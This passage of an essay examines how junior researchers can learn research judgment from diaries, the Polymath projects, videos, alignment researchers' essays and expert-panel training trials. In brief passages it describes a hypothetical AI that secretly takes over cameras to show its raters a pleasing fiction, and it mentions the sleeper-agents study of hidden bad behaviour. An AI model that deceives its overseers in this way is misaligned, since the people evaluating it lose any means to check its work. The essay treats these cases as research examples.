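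The dates are valuable here because they show that Kwa changed his mind three days after carefully arguing for the direction. Someone describing the project a year later might have forgotten the original argument. But Kwa gives only "something like" the takeaway from the conversation, so it is unclear which points Shlegeris made and which were Kwa's own. He also doesn't say how much his confidence fell. A week later he was still working on circuits, perhaps because he valued understanding networks for its own sake, was close to a result, or hadn't decided yet.

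Nanda's team later had similar doubts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why they moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards work they could test on safety-relevant tasks. This suggests that Kwa had recorded an important disagreement early, though it doesn't prove that Shlegeris was right in 2023. Nanda's talk gives a fuller argument than the diary, but he gave it after his team had made the change.

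### Checking Kwa's expectations

Because Kwa wrote down what he expected, readers can compare it with what happened. He was excited about his circuit-finding program because he thought it might beat ACDC, an existing method. Eight months later, he and three colleagues published *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), for which they trained small networks to contain known circuits and tested five ways of finding them. On 16 of these networks, ACDC did significantly better than the kind of program Kwa had been writing.

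| Date of entry | What Kwa expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Writing the program would take two days | He finished a basic version by 15 November |
| 13 November | Testing it on benchmarks might take much longer | He got a first benchmark running on 27 November and was still working on the tests on 5 December |
| 15 November | It might find circuits better than ACDC | ACDC did better in the 2024 comparison |
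| 25 November | Better circuit-finding would help remove abilities from models | He had serious doubts three days later |

Kwa's hope of beating ACDC was not unreasonable. His kind of program came a close third, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the way they trained the networks may have disadvantaged some of the other methods. A learner who judged the decision only by its result would miss this.

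The paper credits Garriga-Alonso with the idea for the project, and Kwa with the first version of the code for a training method that it builds on. In his diary on 25 November, Kwa worried that a method might do well on artificial networks and badly on trained ones, which is close to the problem the paper addresses. Without the credits, a reader could easily have concluded that the comparison grew out of the diary and that this was how Kwa chose his next problem.

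### Reading a junior researcher's diary

Kwa was asking for feedback rather than presenting himself as a model, and on 20 November he wrote that he had been putting off thinking about how to choose between research directions. His journal is therefore more useful as a set of cases to work through than as a record of expert judgment. Readers can ask what they would have checked on the third day of the KataGo project, or whether they would have kept working on circuits after the conversation with Shlegeris. To judge their answers, they would need an experienced researcher's opinion, and the journal contains little of that.

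A novice may still learn some things more easily from Kwa than from an expert. An expert might have looked at KataGo's moves on the first day and not thought to mention it, whereas Kwa's mistake shows why the check is needed.

Kwa's journal format let collaborators add entries, and Garriga-Alonso did so once, to ask what had happened to some promising experiments on what goes wrong when people optimise an imperfect measure of what they want. Kwa replied that he wanted to prove a further theoretical result first, so that he could choose the most convincing demonstration. The question prompted one of the clearest explanations of priorities in the journal. Experienced researchers could add questions to each other's diaries in the same way, using the kinds that interviewers ask in cognitive task analysis.

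### The Polymath projects

In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him find a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem states that if a noughts and crosses board has enough dimensions, any set containing a fixed share of its squares must include a complete line. The existing proof, from 1991, used advanced tools from another field.

The collaboration became known as Polymath. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), its guidelines encouraged people to exchange informal ideas quickly instead of going away to work on separate tasks. After six weeks, Gowers announced that they had found a proof. But a complete record of research can be very hard to read. Writing up the proof took closer to six months, partly because, as Scientific American's *Project Polymath* points out, the argument was scattered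 across hundreds of comments.

Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, counted 1,867 posts by 118 people in this first project. They also studied four later projects, and in all but one of the five, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. A reader therefore mostly sees the thinking of a small group. But *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) describes an earlier analysis by Cranshaw and Kittur, who found that almost everyone in the first project had contributed something influential.

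Gargiulo and colleagues likewise found that one post by an occasional participant could change the direction of the work. They looked for posts whose mathematical terms differed from those in recent posts but came up often in later ones. This method can find possible turning points among thousands of comments, but it measures influence rather than quality. A post proposing a bad idea could score highly if many later posts used its terms to explain why it was wrong.

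These studies covered only projects that led to a publication, so they provide little evidence about failure. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections, mentions several projects that started well and then stalled. The stalled projects could still be useful because their discussions were public. Researchers later used ideas from one of them, on the hot spots conjecture, in a separate paper.

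Most of the recollections are about a project that began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The participants, later joined by James Maynard, lowered this number to 246. During the project, Gergely Harcos posted several "proofs" of a claim that turned out to be false. They are still on the blog, and he doesn't regret posting them, because he thinks they honestly show how people do mathematics.

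At another point, the group needed to raise a measure of their method's efficiency above 2. They raised it to 1.845, then 1.937, then 1.951, and seemed to be approaching 2 without ever reaching it. After several weeks, they found a trick that raised it to 2.018. Someone reading only the finished proof would not know that the group kept going for so long as their gains shrank, or that they succeeded by changing the method instead of refining it further.

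Terence Tao, who hosted much of the discussion, is unusually frank about how he got involved. He was already working on a project that he expected to take months or years. With ten minutes' work on the prime problem, he had a chance to hold a world record, however briefly. He kept trying to return to his "real" work, but eventually shelved that project. Tao was looking back after the prime project had succeeded, so he may have simplified the story. Still, his account shows that leading researchers also choose problems because they are fun and give quick feedback.

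The public discussion helped some people who took no part in it. David Roberts, who works in a different area of mathematics, found that participants discussed and explained tools that specialists normally use without comment. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, which experts can put into words once they realise someone needs it. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate, said he could not follow most of the proof but had gained an overview of its strategy and how it fitted into the field. He had been attending a weekly seminar on the subject with a professor, which probably made the discussion much easier to follow.

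### Open notebooks and video

In laboratory science, the nearest equivalent to Polymath is open-notebook science, in which researchers put their notebooks online as they work, including failed experiments. The chemist Jean-Claude Bradley introduced the term in 2006. Other scientists can use these notebooks to avoid repeating failures. But like Hans Krebs's notebooks, they record what a researcher did more reliably than why, which limits their use for learning judgment.

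Written notes also omit things a camera would capture. Samo Burja argues in *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* (2019) that online video lets people pass on tacit knowledge on a scale never possible before. His main example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who couldn't find a coach. Yego watched videos of a Norwegian champion, took detailed notes and tried to copy the movements. He trained for over a decade before he got a coach, and won the world championship in 2015.

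Burja thinks video could help science too, because it can show things experimenters don't know they know. He points to JoVE, a journal that has published videos of laboratory techniques since 2006. Such videos would have suited the laser builders Collins studied, who needed to see how others had arranged the equipment.

The argument is weaker for research judgment. Burja's definition of tacit knowledge includes knowing how to assess a start-up company, but the knowledge he expects video to spread is "visually apparent". Yego could see other javelin throwers' technique on video and measure every throw he made. A video of someone deciding which experiment to run next may show only a person staring at a screen, unless they think aloud. Yego is also one exceptional success, and articles about the power of YouTube don't include the people who watched the same videos and didn't improve.

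### Choosing whom to watch

Burja's argument inspired a list of "tacit knowledge videos" on LessWrong, which covers subjects from cooking to machine learning. It includes Nanda's recordings and a roughly six-hour series in which Gowers tries to solve a geometry problem that is harder than it looks. The compiler invites, but doesn't require, people who suggest a video to describe the background of the person in it, such as awards, publications or years at a prestigious company.

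One commenter doubted that these signs of success had much to do with how useful a video was. Another objected to the list's finance recommendations, which included Martin Shkreli, an investor convicted of fraud. This commenter suspected that Shkreli was listed because he was famous, and pointed out that charlatans can hide behind unpredictable returns. Research has a milder version of this problem, because a researcher may become well known after one lucky project.

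Viewers can also choose badly among real experts, because the best researchers may not be the ones who think aloud most clearly. As a partial solution, a third commenter suggested applying a rule from an earlier LessWrong list of textbooks, which required everyone to compare their recommendation with at least two others on the same subject. This would at least ensure that anyone recommending a video had watched some alternatives.

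The compiler of the list wasn't sure the videos worked. He asked for examples of people who had benefited, and said interest in the videos might be due to their novelty.

### Why these records are rare

A process record can be quick to make. Nanda found his three-hour walkthrough much easier to produce than a paper, and most of Kwa's entries are only a few paragraphs long. Several Polymath participants were surprised by how much time they had spent, but they spent most of it on the mathematics. The bigger drawbacks seem to come from other people seeing the work.

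One of these is embarrassment. Pace Nielsen, who contributed to the project on primes before he had a permanent position, said many mathematicians had told him they were impressed by his bravery. Some of his mistakes would never have become public in an ordinary collaboration. Maynard thought it was fortunate that he hadn't realised how many people were reading, because this made him more willing to post half-formed ideas. Researchers who know how many people are reading may keep such ideas to themselves. Kwa also had to be willing to tell his readers which mentors had turned him down.

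Junior researchers may also get little credit for contributing to a public project. Nielsen and Maynard both warned that hiring or tenure committees might not know how to judge such contributions. Harcos found that his participation attracted far more attention than his other work, but he was already a professor.

Polymath may also be hard to repeat. Inverse's *Dream Teams* reports that Niki Kittur, who studied the first project, considers it "a bit of a perfect storm" that arrived when people were experimenting with new ways to collaborate online.

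Confidentiality is probably a more serious obstacle in AI alignment. Researchers at AI companies can't broadcast their screens while they work on unreleased models, and some safety work involves information that could help people misuse AI. This may be why the most detailed public records tend to involve toy networks and board games. Learners can see how someone investigates a network that plays Othello, but not how a company's safety team decides which problems in its current models to study first.

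Finally, having an audience may change what researchers choose to record and how they think while recording (a form of reactivity). A researcher could reduce several of these problems by keeping a private diary and publishing it after the project ends, unedited except to remove anything confidential. The entries would still have been written before the outcome was known. But unless the researcher promised in advance to publish the diary, they could quietly discard it if the project went badly.

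## What do essays and interviews on choosing problems add?

In essays and interviews, researchers can explain why they work on one problem and not another, which recordings and diaries rarely show. But they are looking back, usually on work that went well, and they often give a rule without saying when it applies. Several alignment researchers have described their methods in enough detail for a reader to try them. Some of the most useful details came out only when someone questioned the researchers.

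### Testing ideas on paper

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes how he looks for ways to train an AI that won't strategically deceive people or resist correction. He thinks of a training method that might work, then tries to tell a plausible story about how it could fail. If he can, he rejects the method, even if he isn't sure the failure would happen.

For example, suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan they rate highest. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way nobody can detect and shows people a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. He sees nothing in this story that contradicts what he knows about the world, so he looks for another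 method.

Christiano's main reason is speed, since it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. A method that survives should also have a good chance of working however AI develops, because he will have considered such a wide range of cases. ARC, the research organisation he founded, acknowledges that this approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic AI models.

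Christiano also tests the failure stories by adding detail to see whether they contain a contradiction. In one story, an AI predicted everything by simulating the world atom by atom. He realised this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the same failure arose with an AI that used a simpler model built from concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to improving the training method.

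Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to make him change methods. Years earlier, people had pointed out a problem with iterated amplification, an approach in which AI assistants help people judge another AI's work. Shah thought Christiano's later reason for looking beyond amplification was mostly a clearer version of that earlier objection, and asked what had changed.

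Christiano replied that his bar is low, because he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. But he also said that he had probably always been able to tell a failure story about iterated amplification, and that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. So he had kept working on an approach that he apparently should have rejected under his published rule. He explained that there is no clear line between changing a method and replacing it. This is reasonable, but anyone using the rule then also has to judge which flaws are worth trying to fix, and the rule doesn't help with that.

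Mark Xu (2022), in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, tries to fill in the steps between proposing a method and finding a counterexample. Most of the content came from long conversations with his colleague Christiano, in which Xu in effect drew out part of Christiano's method.

Mark Xu divides the work into four activities: deciding what should happen in realistic cases, working out what this implies for very simple cases, writing an algorithm that handles the simple cases, and looking for cases where the algorithm goes wrong. He often spends a day or two on one activity but would start to worry after about three days, because he gets feedback by moving between activities.

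One of his simple cases comes from work on getting an AI to report what it knows. Two cameras point at a diamond, and each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

- Camera 1 = diamond OR hack 1
- Camera 2 = diamond OR hack 2

If someone asks the AI whether the diamond is there, its answer should depend on "diamond". An answer that depended on "camera 1 AND camera 2" would be wrong whenever someone had hacked both cameras and taken the diamond. Mark Xu then supposes that a single hack affects both cameras. The formula for each camera becomes "diamond OR hack", and swapping the two words makes no difference, so nothing in the model distinguishes a diamond from a hack. He then asks what feature of the real situation he has left out.

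The case also clarifies his tip to be as specific as possible. He often means using a precisely defined artificial example, though many people take the tip to mean using a real-world one. For instance, he would define strings of 1,000 bits and call a string a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1, rather than imagine pictures of animals, some of which are dogs. As Polanyi said of maxims, the tip helps people who already know which kind of detail matters, but others need the example.

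Mark Xu wants researchers to know what they hope to learn before they explore, and to have concrete progress to point to within days or weeks. One commenter objected that this advice would have ruled out some great science. Darwin, the commenter wrote, spent five years on the *Beagle* basically for fun, then about a year and a half trying to explain why species change, with little obvious progress for much of that time. The commenter knew Xu had said at the start that he was describing one way to do one type of research, but worried that readers would forget this by the end of a long list of tips.

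### Trying ideas quickly

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, usually tests ideas on a language model. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he recommends starting with 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If that isn't enough, he tries adding examples of what he wants to the prompt, then generating many answers and picking the best, then training the model on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is generally his last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

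His reason for this order is that researchers should reduce their uncertainty as fast as possible, an idea he takes from Jacob Steinhardt. A single message can sometimes reveal enough to make a large training run unnecessary. He also tries to keep experiments under about 16 hours, so he can run one overnight, look at the results in the morning and prepare the next during the day.

These tips don't cover how to choose a project. Perez discussed that with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. He sometimes starts with a problem and looks for an approach, and sometimes starts with a promising result and works out later what it might be useful for. He thinks many alignment researchers underrate starting with a result, and has seen junior ones spend a month reading about the field instead.

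Perez is wary of projects where each experiment takes more than a day or the first takes a month to set up. He also writes a two-page proposal and sends it to people whose views he respects. The most relevant reply at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful.

When Balesni asked about moments that had changed a project, Perez described two. In one, he had a data company writing test questions to reveal whether a model had undesirable traits, such as seeking power. Each round took about a week. He can't remember what prompted the idea, but he had a strong sense that language models should be able to write the questions. He told his collaborators on a Friday that he would try it, and had working tests by the end of the weekend. In the other, he was an intern at DeepMind, searching through Google queries for hard questions to ask models.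 A colleague suggested having a language model write them, and sent him some excellent ones straight after their meeting.

The DeepMind project came first, so Perez's strong sense may have come partly from his colleague's suggestion. An interviewer using the critical decision method would have gone back to that Friday and asked Perez what he had recently seen models do and whether the problem reminded him of anything. Balesni instead moved on to how new capabilities might create similar opportunities, so readers learn little about what prompted Perez's good hunch.

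Perez also said that he decides whether to leave a project by comparing it with the best alternative, because a project that is making slow progress always seems worth continuing if he considers it alone. He could make this comparison because he had already spent about 20% of his time on the test questions as a side project. But he advises most junior researchers not to split their time as he did, since a newcomer might need about 20 hours a week just to keep up with a project before contributing anything. He suggests that they learn about alternatives by talking to people, or pause for a week to try one.

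Nanda likewise favours quick experiments, but separates exploring from testing hypotheses. A researcher who is exploring might begin with a vague question, such as what changes when developers train a language model to chat. A hypothesis would be more specific, for example that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker where the message ends. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a hypothesis when they should still be exploring. He tells them to ask whether they are learning fast enough, and to change what they are doing if they haven't learned anything recently. For a first project, he suggests taking a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper.

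Nanda's 2025 advice came partly from elicitation. He gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, about 200,000 tokens of his past posts and a long voice memo, and named it as co-author of the first post in the sequence. This is a quick way to collect advice that an expert has scattered over several years, and people may mention things aloud that they would leave out of an essay. But an expert recording a voice memo doesn't go back over a particular decision unless someone asks about one. A language model may also fill gaps with standard advice, and readers can't tell which sentences began that way.

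### Where the advice conflicts

MAIA, an AI alignment group for MIT students, includes pieces by Christiano, Perez and Nanda on the same recommended reading list. A student who read them all might not know whether to start by working through ideas on paper or by experimenting with a chatbot.

| Researcher | Kind of research | How to test an idea | When to worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Training methods that work in the worst plausible case | Look for one plausible story of failure | When he can tell such a story |
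| Mark Xu | The same | Work through very simple cases by hand | After about three days on one activity |
| Perez | Experiments on language models, excluding the study of their internal workings | Run the cheapest informative experiment first | When an experiment takes more than a day |
| Nanda | Mainly the internal workings of language models | Explore first, then design experiments that separate hypotheses | When you haven't learned anything recently |

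Christiano and Perez both want the fastest feedback they can get, but part of the conflict between them comes from the different questions they are trying to answer. Christiano wants a method that works even in the worst plausible case. An experiment in which today's models behave well can't show that a method meets this standard, because future models might behave differently. Perez often wants to know what current models do and which techniques work on them, and the quickest way to find out is to run experiments.

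They also qualify their own advice. Christiano thinks people should do theory and experiments in parallel, and sees perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming. Perez says experiments help less when researchers are unsure what would be worth demonstrating. His example is the "sleeper agents" project, which tested whether safety training removes hidden bad behaviour from models. During the project, his collaborator Evan Hubinger took a week to think about which kinds of failure to demonstrate.

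Differences in the kind of research don't explain every disagreement. One critic commented that others should not imitate Perez's way of choosing projects. The critic said that a researcher who starts with whatever seems quick and easy, and pays attention to what other people talk about, will produce publications, but someone else would have done almost all of that work anyway.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't listen to his advice on choosing projects. He believes some existing research agendas are promising and need more people to carry them out quickly and well. He agrees that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. He said he should have mentioned this in the interview.

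Perez and his critic could both run experiments on language models and still disagree, because they have different views of what the field needs more of. A newcomer is poorly placed to settle that question, so they may have to decide whose judgment to trust before following either one's advice.

### Asking how ideas arise

L Rudolf L conducted structured interviews with three researchers, including Nanda, and talked less formally with several others. He asked what a bright, technically able person trying to learn fast would get wrong without realising, or would be unable to fix quickly. His question resembles the one about novices in the critical decision method, but it was about research in general rather than one incident. He identified three general skills: research taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication.

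He did challenge one of these. Several people told him that junior researchers jump to conclusions, and he asked whether they could avoid this just by thinking carefully about how the evidence might be misleading. Most said yes, and that many people need only one round of peer review to learn it, so he almost dropped the skill from his list. An essayist working alone might never have learned that the advice mattered less than it seemed to.

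L Rudolf L recalls that when he got stuck on the mathematics in his master's thesis, he would go to a PhD student who was supervising him, and they would make more progress in an hour than he had made in several hours alone. A professor would then try something that worked within fifteen minutes. L Rudolf L attributes their speed mainly to a better gut feeling for the next step. This memory would have been a good starting point for a more detailed interview, because to learn from it, a reader would need to know what the professor tried, what in the problem suggested it, and what the professor considered but didn't try.

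He suspects that much of a mentor's value comes from saving time. A big machine learning experiment might take a month to set up and run, whereas a mentor could give detailed feedback on ten ideas in an hour. He estimates that the mentor is about 7,000 times faster, which is roughly right if a month is counted as 720 hours and the mentor spends six minutes on each idea (a ratio of 7,200).

This ratio counts nights and weekends. If we count only the month's 160 working hours, it falls to 1,600, and for one of Perez's 16-hour experiments it is 160. L Rudolf L accepts that a mentor's feedback is less reliable than an experiment's, but infers that mentors matter more when other feedback is slow. Mentors should therefore be especially valuable for choosing problems, though they may also have had few chances to learn whether their own choices were good.

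In *How to do conceptual research*, Nguyen (2024) came closer to the critical decision method by asking Caspar Oesterheld how particular ideas arose. Nguyen credits him with two important ideas. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that people may have reason to cooperate with distant strangers who think as they do, even if they can never communicate. Safe Pareto improvements are ways to change how agents bargain without making any of them worse off.

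Asking about one idea makes it harder for an expert to give only general advice. It also lets the interviewer check records from the time, such as drafts or emails. But starting with ideas that became important, like interviewing physicists about completed projects, reveals little about what the researcher gave up.

### Do the best performers give the best advice?

People read these essays partly because the authors are successful. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested whether success is a good guide to the quality of someone's advice, in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. (This is the same Wilson who argued with Nisbett that people often can't report their own thinking.)

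The Association for Psychological Science describes the main experiment in *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*. One hundred people played six rounds of a game in which they had 60 seconds to find as many words as possible on a board of letters, and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people also played six rounds, and some of them received advice from a randomly chosen adviser after the first round.

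The best performers believed they had given the best advice, but on average their advice helped no more than other people's. Those who received it thought it had helped more, although they didn't know how well their adviser had played. A similar study with darts gave similar results.

To find out why the top performers' advice seemed better, two assistants rated the advice on seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, but that number was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped. Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled players may leave out basics that have become automatic, explain things poorly, or offer more suggestions than anyone can use.

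This is a reason to be careful with long lists of research tips. Perez's tips range from reinforcement learning to keyboard shortcuts and flu jabs. One researcher he supervised found them useful enough to make into flashcards, but people in the experiment also thought longer advice had helped them.

Still, the advisers in the word game had played for only six minutes, and the people they advised had only five rounds to improve. Young (2022) points out in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that people might have benefited from more suggestions with more time to absorb them. Perez and Nanda have also supervised many newcomers, which gives them a chance to see what people misunderstand and may be a better reason to listen to them than their own success.

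Levari and colleagues also distinguish advice on how to do something from advice on what to do. A billionaire investor might be unable to teach anyone to invest but still give good tips on what to buy. Similarly, a researcher's list of promising problems could be more valuable than an account of how they find such problems, though working from the list won't teach a newcomer to write one.

### The failures nobody writes about

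Researchers rarely publish advice based on methods that didn't work for them, and few people would read it if they did. Published advice therefore has survivorship bias, because it comes mostly from people who succeeded. Suppose 200 researchers ignore early criticism of their ideas and 10 of them do important work, while 50 listen to criticism and 10 of them do important work. Half of the successful researchers could truthfully say that ignoring criticism had worked for them. But only 5% of those who ignored criticism succeeded, compared with 20% of those who listened.

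The commenter who cited Darwin also relied on a successful case. Other naturalists may have spent years on ships, following their curiosity, without discovering anything important. To compare Darwin's approach with Mark Xu's, we would need to know how often each fails.

Christiano's essay suffers from this less than most because he published it before his method had succeeded, so readers can follow what happened next, as they can with a diary. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. The following year, Mark Xu wrote about a report on getting AIs to reveal what they know. He and his colleagues had thought one of its proposals might work, but none had. Xu thought they had learned a lot about where the difficulties lay, which is what Christiano hoped to get from failed proposals, although an outsider would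 find it hard to measure.

Advice can also be out of date by the time someone reads it. Early in his career, Perez would spend a month thinking and reading before starting a project. He later decided that much of the existing work wasn't relevant to alignment, and favoured running his own experiments. He now thinks the best approach depends on the topic, and reads briefly to see how much useful work there is. If he had written an essay at either of the earlier stages, it would have given readers a simpler and probably worse rule.

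### Reasons that a recording can't show

Christiano's essay has these problems, but a recording could not replace it. Someone who watched him reject a training method because of a far-fetched story about hacked cameras might think he expected the story to come true, or that he was being pedantic. They could watch for hours without learning that he was looking for a method that works in the worst case, because he would have no reason to repeat this every time he rejected a method.

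Perez's choice of topic in 2024 also depended on a view of the field that his experiments wouldn't show. He was working on making models harder to trick into bad behaviour because he thought they would soon be capable enough for such behaviour to do serious harm. A reader who knows this reason can judge whether it still applies, rather than copying the topic from the experiments alone, perhaps after the reason no longer holds.

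Readers can learn more by using essays and process records together. Nanda points readers to his recorded sessions and his Othello account as examples of exploration. His later advice to explore quickly and prioritise information suggests a good reason for his rush to train a new probe in the Othello project, which could otherwise look like impatience. That may not have been his reason at the time.

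## Do learners improve by studying experts' recorded reasoning?

Learners can get better at some tasks by studying how experts reason, particularly if they make each decision themselves before seeing what the expert did. Simply watching an expert can make them more confident without making them better. Most of these trials used tasks with accepted answers, such as multiple-choice tests and set scenarios, and gave quick feedback. No trial appears to have tested whether studying experts' records makes people better at choosing research problems.

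### Reading how stronger students think

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes one of the earliest tests, in which Bloom and Broder (1950) asked college students to think aloud while answering difficult multiple-choice questions. Weak students tended to check whether they knew the answer, and if they didn't, they skipped the question or guessed. Strong students treated the question as a problem to solve. They ruled out options that seemed wrong and used anything related they knew, so they might end up guessing between two options instead of four.

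Bloom and Broder then gave the weak students the strong students' protocols. They didn't tell the weak students what to do differently, because they thought a strategy would only stick if students discovered it themselves. The weak students' scores went up.

This result is encouraging, but Klein and Borders don't say how large the improvement was or whether Bloom and Broder had a comparison group, and the students may have improved partly through practice. The strong students' habit of ruling out the wrong options first was also easy to put into words once someone had noticed it, which makes it relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. A weak student can use it on the next question, whereas judging whether an odd result deserves a month of work depends on much more background knowledge.

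### Courses based on expert interviews

Most later trials gave learners a course based on cognitive task analysis (CTA) instead of the raw records. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon compared CTA-based instruction with instruction whose content came from other sources. Learners who received CTA-based instruction scored 0.871 standard deviations higher on average (Hedges's g), a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in a CTA-based course would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

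The effects varied substantially with the method of CTA and the setting, so a research mentor shouldn't expect the same benefit. The average is also hard to interpret because, as Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, earlier trials did not separate the effect of the content's source from the effect of its presentation. If a CTA-based course sets out a procedure step by step and an expert's usual lecture does not, students might do better because the course includes steps the expert would have left out, or because it is better organised. A fairer trial would present both sets of content in the same way.

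Biology courses provide some of the evidence closest to research training. In *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction*, Feldon, Timmer and colleagues (2010) used cognitive task analysis (CTA) in biology teaching and studied its effects on students' laboratory reports and on how many students stayed in the subject. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives the reasons for a double-blind trial of this kind of teaching in genetics, molecular biology and cell biology. According to the abstract, professors leave out steps that have become automatic, so students must work out the missing steps while following the rest. This extra load may make them learn less and lose motivation.

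A double-blind quasi-experiment with 2,078 students on an undergraduate biology course tested the effect of varying this load. (In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups without assigning each person to one at random.) Students in the treatment group wrote significantly better laboratory reports at the end of the semester and were more confident in their ability. But confidence after the course was not significantly related to performance once the researchers accounted for initial confidence and other differences between students. So students who feel a course has helped them may be wrong about how much.

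Writing a laboratory report requires some scientific judgment, such as deciding what the data support. But someone else has usually chosen the question and knows roughly what the result should be, and a marker can check whether the student's conclusion follows from the data. These courses may therefore help newcomers interpret experiments but not decide which ones are worth doing.

Training based on CTA may also improve performance at work. Militello used interviews about real cases to write simulated emergencies that trained doctors at a children's hospital to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She says the training improved recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes. These improvements matter more than higher test scores. But practising in a simulator could have helped the doctors even if the scenarios had come from a textbook.

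### Comparing decisions with an expert panel

ShadowBox, which Gary Klein helped develop, lets learners compare their decisions with those of experts who aren't there. It began with Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, who wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

Learners read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a set of options, usually three to six, and write down their reasons. The options may be actions to take, goals to prioritize, things to watch for or information to get. Learners then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, with a summary of the experts' reasons. If the experts disagreed, learners also see a minority view. Finally, they write down what the experts noticed that they had missed. Klein and Borders think that learners benefit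 mostly from comparing reasons, and that wanting to match the experts' ranking keeps them interested.

Hintze tested this with fire officers. Klein and Borders later ran trials with Marines and Army officers, using scenarios about dealing with civilians during military operations. In one scenario, they had to take control of a large Iraqi village where a militia might be hostile.

| Learners | Training | Comparison group | Agreement with the experts |
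|---|---|---|---|
| 29 recently promoted fire officers | Four scenarios in a day | 15 of the officers, who did the scenarios without seeing the experts' answers | Average score of 86.9 on the last scenario, against 73.6 |
| 60 Marines | Four scenarios in about three hours, on paper | 31 of the Marines, who did the scenarios without seeing the experts' answers | 59% of top choices matched on the last scenario, against 44% |
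| 30 Army officers | Four scenarios in about 47 minutes, on a tablet | None | 58% of top choices matched on the last scenario, up from 48% on the first |

The Marines' agreement with the experts rose from 46% on the first scenario to 59% on the last, a gain of 13 percentage points that Klein and Borders describe as a 28% improvement. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so the average Marine matched the experts on about half a decision more in the last scenario than in the first. This is a respectable result for three hours of training without a teacher. Of the 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers, 20 improved and eight got worse. In the comparison group, 14 improved and 17 got worse.

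Each trial has weaknesses. Hintze didn't take account of the fire officers' starting scores, so the groups may have differed from the beginning. He also led a classroom discussion, which may have helped as much as the written answers. All the Marines who saw the experts' answers came from one base, while about half the comparison group came from another, though Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the bases. The Army officers had no comparison group and all did the scenarios in the same order, so they might have improved because they got used to the format or because the last scenario was easier. (Scores on the first and last scenarios had been similar in the trial with Marines, which makes the second explanation less likely.)

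### Is agreement with experts the same as better judgment?

All three trials measured agreement with experts, so the value of their results depends on which experts were chosen. The training in Klein and Borders's military scenarios was meant to teach people to try to gain civilians' trust. Klein and Borders excluded five of their eight experts for these scenarios because their answers did not fit that approach. The five had extensive combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. Excluding them was reasonable if the approach was right, and Klein and Borders had based it on interviews with 41 police officers and soldiers, including people whose peers and supervisors thought they handled civilians well. But the trial could not test whether the approach was right, because the experts who disagreed with it had been removed.

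The Marines found the choice of experts confusing. From what they had seen overseas, they tended to think of an expert as someone who took no risks and had little interest in good relations with civilians. The trainers had to explain beforehand that these experts were skilled at getting cooperation without making people angry.

Someone choosing a panel of alignment researchers would have the same difficulty. Ethan Perez chooses projects by starting with whatever gives quick results, but his critic thought others would do that work anyway. If the panel left out researchers who share the critic's view, learners might come to agree with the panel more often, but they would have learned only one side of an unsettled dispute.

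The measure also ignored the Marines' reasons, so a learner could score well by working out that the panel liked friendly options, without noticing anything new about the situation, while one who understood the experts' reasons but disagreed with them would score badly. Klein and Borders asked learners separately what they would do and what they thought the experts would do, and used only the first answer. This should have reduced the temptation to guess what the panel wanted, but learners could still have tried to please the trainers.

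Klein and Borders were uncertain whether closer agreement with experts leads to better performance at work, and hoped to find out by following nurses into their first hospital jobs. Two years later, Klein (2018) again described judging ShadowBox training by how closely trainees matched the experts' rankings.

Scoring is also difficult in tactical decision games, an older kind of military training in which people read about a situation and write the orders they would give. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) reviews five ways to score the games, but notes that experts usually debate the answers instead, which makes it hard to give structured feedback. Klein and Borders believe, without data, that a small group with a skilled leader learns more from these games than from ShadowBox, though they have seen mediocre leaders get disappointing results. A good mentor who discusses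 each decision with a student might therefore do better than any written panel, but most people who turn to research records do so because they don't have such a mentor.

### Explaining the steps yourself

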